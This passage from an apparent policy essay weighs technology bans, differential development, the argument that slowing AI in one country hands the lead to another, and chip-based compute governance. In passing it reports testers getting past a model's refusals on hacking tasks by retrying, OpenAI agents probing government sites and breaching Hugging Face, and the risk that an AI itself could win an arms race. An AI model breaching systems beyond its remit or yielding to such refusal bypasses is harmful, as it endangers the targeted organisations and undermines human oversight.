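By 2025, the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines had more than 160 members, which had destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Russia, China and the United States had never joined. That year Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving, and their withdrawals took effect six months later, between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which had used mines extensively in Ukraine.

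The trade model treats all countries as identical, so it counts only how many have joined. But these five governments gave more weight to one hostile neighbour outside the treaty than to 160 friendly countries inside it. They also influenced one another. The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended withdrawal in March 2025, and Finland's government announced its own plan two weeks later. Departures can therefore spread as joining does, with each one making the next easier.

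Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the mine ban treaty, so military threat alone does not explain the withdrawals. Ukraine announced it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty says that a country at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the fighting ends. These events are strong evidence that governments may abandon a useful weapon in peacetime and want it back when they expect an invasion. Landmines are also cheap and easy to make, so a country that renounces them can produce them again quickly. Rebuilding an abandoned nuclear programme would take much longer.

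### Developing defences before the danger

An agreement that depends on a hostile government may never be possible. The alternative is to make sure defences arrive before the dangerous capability, as Drexler proposed with his targeted delay. Bostrom later called this differential technological development. Sandberg describes it in *Differential Technology Development* as changing the relative timing of technologies so that some reduce the risks of others.

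A protective technology can modify the dangerous one, as electronic locks on nuclear weapons do. It can also work separately to limit the damage, as a vaccine does, or replace the dangerous technology, as new refrigerants replaced CFCs.

Suppose a dangerous capability would arrive in ten years and a defence against it in twelve, leaving two years without protection. If the capability came three years later, or the defence three years sooner, the defence would be ready a year before the danger. A restriction that gained those three years could be worthwhile even if some work moved abroad.

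Defences also require less agreement than bans. A ban works only if every country decides correctly. If twenty countries independently decide whether to build something dangerous, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly going ahead, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A defence needs only one country to fund it, so if each has a 5% chance of doing so, there is a 64% chance that somebody develops it. Sandberg uses this argument to support having many independent funders.

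His clearest example is encryption. A powerful enough quantum computer could break many of the codes that now protect data, so researchers have developed replacements. The US standards agency published its first standards for them in 2024, before anyone had built such a computer. Inventing a defence first is not enough, because users still have to install the new codes and spies can store data now to decrypt later.

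Critics object that protective and dangerous work are hard to separate. An experiment that helps vaccine makers learn which mutations to watch for may also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Even experts can miss a military use. Soviet censors saw no military value in the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's research on how surfaces reflect radar, so they let him publish it in the 1960s, and American engineers later used it to design stealth aircraft. A government can also call a weapons programme defensive, as Russian officials still do with the Soviet biological weapons programme.

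Sandberg accepts that such judgements are often unreliable. He thinks they are easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, as with experiments meant to make a virus spread more easily, or when a technology improves gradually enough for people to see problems coming. Many general-purpose technologies, whose uses nobody can list in advance, meet neither condition. Funding defences is still a reasonable precaution for them, but it is a poor reason to assume faster research will make people safer overall.

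Sandberg also compares past bans and finds that they tended to work when a technology needed large, visible facilities, few people wanted it, and a single authority could make and enforce the decision, and to fail when small, cheap laboratories could do the work and many people wanted the result. The table applies the conditions for a successful agreement to four treaties, including the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections.

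| Condition | CFCs | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons, 1975–1992 | Landmines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable countries joined | Eventually all | Most, but not India, Pakistan or Israel | Both superpowers | Not Russia, China or the United States |
| Staying out was costly | Yes, through lost trade and aid | Partly, through supply controls and pressure from allies | Hardly | Hardly |
| Others could detect violations | Yes, after several years | Usually at declared sites, less often elsewhere | Poorly | Often, once armies laid the mines |
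| Others responded effectively | Yes, in the main case | Sometimes, but not with North Korea | Not for most of the period | Not tested by the withdrawals, which were legal |
| Members had an alternative | Yes, new chemicals | Often, an ally's protection | Yes, nuclear weapons for the superpowers | Not a sufficient one, according to the five that left |
| Result | Nearly complete phase-out, with one large known violation | Nine nuclear powers | A large secret Soviet programme | Millions of mines destroyed, then five withdrawals |

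## The claim that slowing AI in one country hands it to another

No treaty limits the capability of the AI systems a country may build, so a government that slows its own companies cannot be sure that others will slow theirs. The argument that someone else will build a dangerous technology anyway now appears most often in debates about AI. In her Time essay *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), Katja Grace of AI Impacts describes the fear that if a safer laboratory pauses, a more reckless one, perhaps in China, may control the future.

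### The argument for staying ahead and Grace's reply

Chinese companies are already developing advanced AI, so if American companies stopped, the Chinese ones could take the lead just by continuing, as Drexler feared a repressive state might. The case for staying ahead is strongest if the follower is close behind and less careful, and if the first country to build a very capable system gains a lasting advantage. Under those conditions, a pause would gain a few months, but the more careful country would lose its influence.

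Some people who fear that AI will destroy humanity respond by trying to build a safer version first. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that they should also consider preventing anyone from building the dangerous machine, at least while nobody knows how dangerous it is. In a later essay she adds that, unlike in an ordinary arms race, the winner may be the AI itself rather than one of the sides. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* objects more broadly that the races that mattered most were for particular military technologies in wartime, and that the United States doesn't base its car policy on beating China to a better car.

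A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a country values its own success with advanced AI at 1, a rival's success at 0.5, a catastrophe at 0, and a world where both stop until the technology is safe at 1. If its own project has a 10% chance of catastrophe and the rival's has a 20% chance, continuing is worth 0.9 and stopping while the rival continues is worth 0.4. The country should then stop only if doing so would give it more than an 83% chance of getting the rival to stop too.

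If the chance of catastrophe is 50% when the careful developer continues and 60% when the rival is left to build the technology, continuing is worth 0.5 and leaving it to the rival is worth 0.2. Stopping is now the better choice if the chance that the rival also stops is above 37.5%. People who think a careful developer would probably avoid catastrophe therefore have good reason to reject a unilateral pause, while those who think any developer would probably cause one can support a pause with a much lower chance of cooperation.

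### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. American companies built every model that led the index from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by 7 months on average, and the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months.

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download the numbers that determine a model's behaviour and run it on their own computers. The leading American models are closed, which means the companies that make them keep those numbers private. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

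For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in hacking ability by giving models 70 short tasks and simulated attacks on computer networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, it got about as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a similar gap for the newer GLM-5.3.

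| Comparison | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | General | 7 months on average |
| Open and closed models, January–May 2026 (Epoch AI) | General | 4 months on average |
| Open and closed models, most of 2025 (AISI) | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| Open and closed models, mid-2026 (AISI) | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Open and closed models, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | Hacking | 6–7 months |

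The AISI figures suggest that the gap in hacking ability narrowed. Epoch AI's October figure comes from a different test, so it can't show whether the gap has since widened. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large advances that two closed models made in April 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

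The four-month average may also understate the general gap. It corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's index, and according to Epoch AI, the leaders have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes almost seven months. The four-month and seven-month figures probably differ because the leading score rises in jumps.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index report concludes that the gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). Caixin Global (2026) puts the remaining gap at 2.7%. Even a gap that small would be about 4 points at a score of 150 on Epoch AI's index, or three and a half months of progress at the recent rate. The Stanford report also says the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, but Epoch AI's index does not show this.

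The gap matters little for many purposes. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that the newest open models can do many of the coding tasks that raised Anthropic's revenue to more than $65 billion a year. In July 2026, Axios reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*). That ranking exaggerates their popularity, because most people who use a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude don't go through OpenRouter.

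Critics of a pause are right that the followers' models can be more dangerous to release. A company can monitor and withdraw a closed model but can't recall an open one. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Later in October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Open models also help defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's systems breached it in July.

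### From a short gap to a short delay

Suppose the leading country's best model scores 160, the follower's scores 152, and a model becomes dangerous at 174. Both countries gain 14 points a year, so the leader would reach 174 in 12 months. If the leader stops, the result depends on how fast the follower improves after that.

| Follower's speed after the leader stops | Dangerous model arrives after | Delay |
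|---|---|---|
| Rises by half, to 21 points a year | 13 months | Less than 1 month |
| Stays at 14 points a year | 19 months | 7 months |
| Stays at 14 until the follower reaches 160, then halves | 31 months | 19 months |

The middle row gives the usual argument against a unilateral pause. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, similarly estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a worldwide halt, so they have no reason to understate what a pause could achieve. But their estimate covers only catching up with today's best model. Nobody knows how long it would then take to build superintelligence, by which they mean AI far better than people at every mental task.

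The last row could be realistic if the follower has been relying on the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay close behind. They can make their own discoveries, copy the leaders' methods, or train their models on answers from the leaders' models (often called distillation). Copying and distillation mainly help a company catch up, and only its own discoveries are likely to take it further.

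Others can copy an advance in AI quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, several other companies produced their own within months. Knowing that something is possible saves a follower from spending money on ideas that fail.

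Distillation probably saves more computing power. Epoch AI's essay tentatively concludes that it can reduce the amount a model needs several-fold. If it makes computing power go three times as far, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power can work as if it had three-tenths. Once the company's model matches the best one the leader has released, training on that model's answers adds little, and the company's effective computing power falls back to a tenth of the leader's.

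Followers would still make progress after that. DeepSeek has developed important methods of its own, and two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. In the leader's absence, followers could also hire its researchers and win its customers. If American companies bought fewer chips, chipmakers would want to sell more abroad. American export controls would then largely determine whether Chinese companies could speed up.

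If the invented scores are roughly right, a delay of between 7 and 19 months therefore seems more plausible than no delay or a permanent stop. Whether the delay is worth the loss of influence depends on what people do with the time.

### How the argument affected decisions in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The rule makes sense for a single company, since pausing without a lead may only let a competitor pass it. But if every company adopted the rule, at most one could be required to pause at any given time, and in a close race none would be.

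Companies did pause some work that summer, after their own systems caused security incidents. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It paused more training in late September after further incidents, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

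Competitors kept releasing models. Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August (Hindustan Times, 2026), and Elon Musk's company released Grok 4.6 two days later (9to5Mac, 2026). DeepSeek released a test model on 21 August (Bloomberg, 2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first for a limited group of users (9to5Google, 2026).

These releases are poor evidence of displacement. Epoch AI's essay gives three months as a plausible length for a training run, so the competitors had almost certainly begun training these models before OpenAI paused. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after the August hold ended. A pause of a few weeks is too short to show whether rivals would start new projects in response to a longer one.

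Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to only the first step by itself, and that step was the least likely to let a competitor pull ahead. ANI (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match the commitment, and that Musk endorsed the essay. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat (2026).

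President Trump said the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" on AI development, according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). Yet his government had just agreed with China to create a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks on advanced AI. The talks do not limit what either country can build, but they could make later limits easier to negotiate. They also weaken the assumption that China would refuse any discussion of the risks.

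### Monitoring chips instead of software

Drexler doubted that anyone could verify a ban on AI work, because software is intangible. But training the most capable AI models now requires large facilities that use a great deal of electricity and hold thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories make. Inspectors may therefore be able to check how a country trains AI without finding every copy of a program.

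Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to limit the total number of calculations used to train a model. They expect that a joint stop by those two countries alone would last perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up. They would therefore recruit nearly every other country, using benefits and, if necessary, sanctions.

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
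|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | Allowed without approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about four times as many calculations as the upper limit would allow. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and informants, and would track new ones from the factory. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building. At first, inspectors would need physical access, because nobody has a reliable way to check remotely what a chip is doing.

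By a rough calculation, a hidden group of 16 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper limit in about two years. A country could therefore commit a small violation easily under the proposal, but a large one would be slow unless it hid many more chips.

Better training methods would weaken this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, the 16 chips could do in about four weeks what had taken two years. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives estimates as high as a factor of 60 a year, which would cut the two years to 12 days after only one year. The proposed agreement would therefore also ban research into more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens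 of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. But as Barnett points out, researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Skilled workers would then be moving the technology, as they did in the textile trade, but perhaps faster.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose putting more of the controls into the chips themselves. Their "Compute Pause Button" includes limits built into the hardware, licences that chips would need to operate, and a worldwide register of chip owners. They acknowledge that some of these mechanisms, especially those that require hardware changes, are not ready to use.

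### How governments could lose the option

Barnett, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that governments may later be unable to restrain AI. Smugglers and ordinary buyers are spreading chips to more places. Researchers are also learning to train one model across several distant groups of chips, each of which might be too small to require monitoring.

Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, Drexler's objection applies again. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running the model may take only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody has a method for proving that a developer has deleted every copy. If the developer has published the weights, governments would have to monitor almost anyone with suitable chips.

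Barnett recommends tracking chips now, keeping chip production concentrated, and developing ways to monitor how people use chips. These steps would be much less burdensome than a halt and would be useful even to a government that only wanted to slow AI down. He admits that nobody can identify when it becomes too late, so his warning is hard to test. But some of the changes he describes, such as researchers learning more efficient methods, are very difficult to reverse, whereas a government can change its policy on training limits.

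### Cheating, dual use and concentrated power

A country could violate the proposed agreement secretly, by hiding chips or research in military sites, or openly, by expelling the inspectors. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite their distrust, so an agreement may be possible despite the risk of secret violations. An open violation may be harder to handle, because the proposal lets countries keep their chips and a government that left could quickly resume large training runs. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend the warning time to a decade or more, but people would lose the benefits of existing AI. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning time and rely on sanctions and, in extreme cases, more forceful action. Threats of force would be much less credible against the United States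 or China than against a smaller country.

AI also has far more uses than nuclear weapons. Hatz reviews critics who point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the work. Limits on calculations partly avoid the problem of sorting good uses from bad because they apply whatever the model is for, but this means they would block a large model meant for medical research as well as one meant for hacking. The research ban would be harder to define, since a method that makes a translation program more efficient may also improve a general model.

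The agreement would also give governments new powers to inspect data centres and monitor researchers, which an authoritarian government could misuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is worse, because one to ten people could control a superintelligent system. Their reply depends on the prediction that someone will soon build such a system and keep control of it. Someone who doubts that prediction would see the surveillance as a definite harm accepted in return for speculative protection.

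Other countries may object to a council that initially has only two members, the United States and China. Hatz reports criticism that such clubs of advanced states divide the world into those with the technology and those without it. China might also reject an agreement that seemed to preserve an American lead, as the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. The small gap between American and Chinese models makes a unilateral American pause less effective, but it may make a joint halt easier for China to accept, because the halt would preserve a much smaller advantage than the American nuclear monopoly of 1946. The United States would still have to give up most of the benefit of its larger supply of chips.
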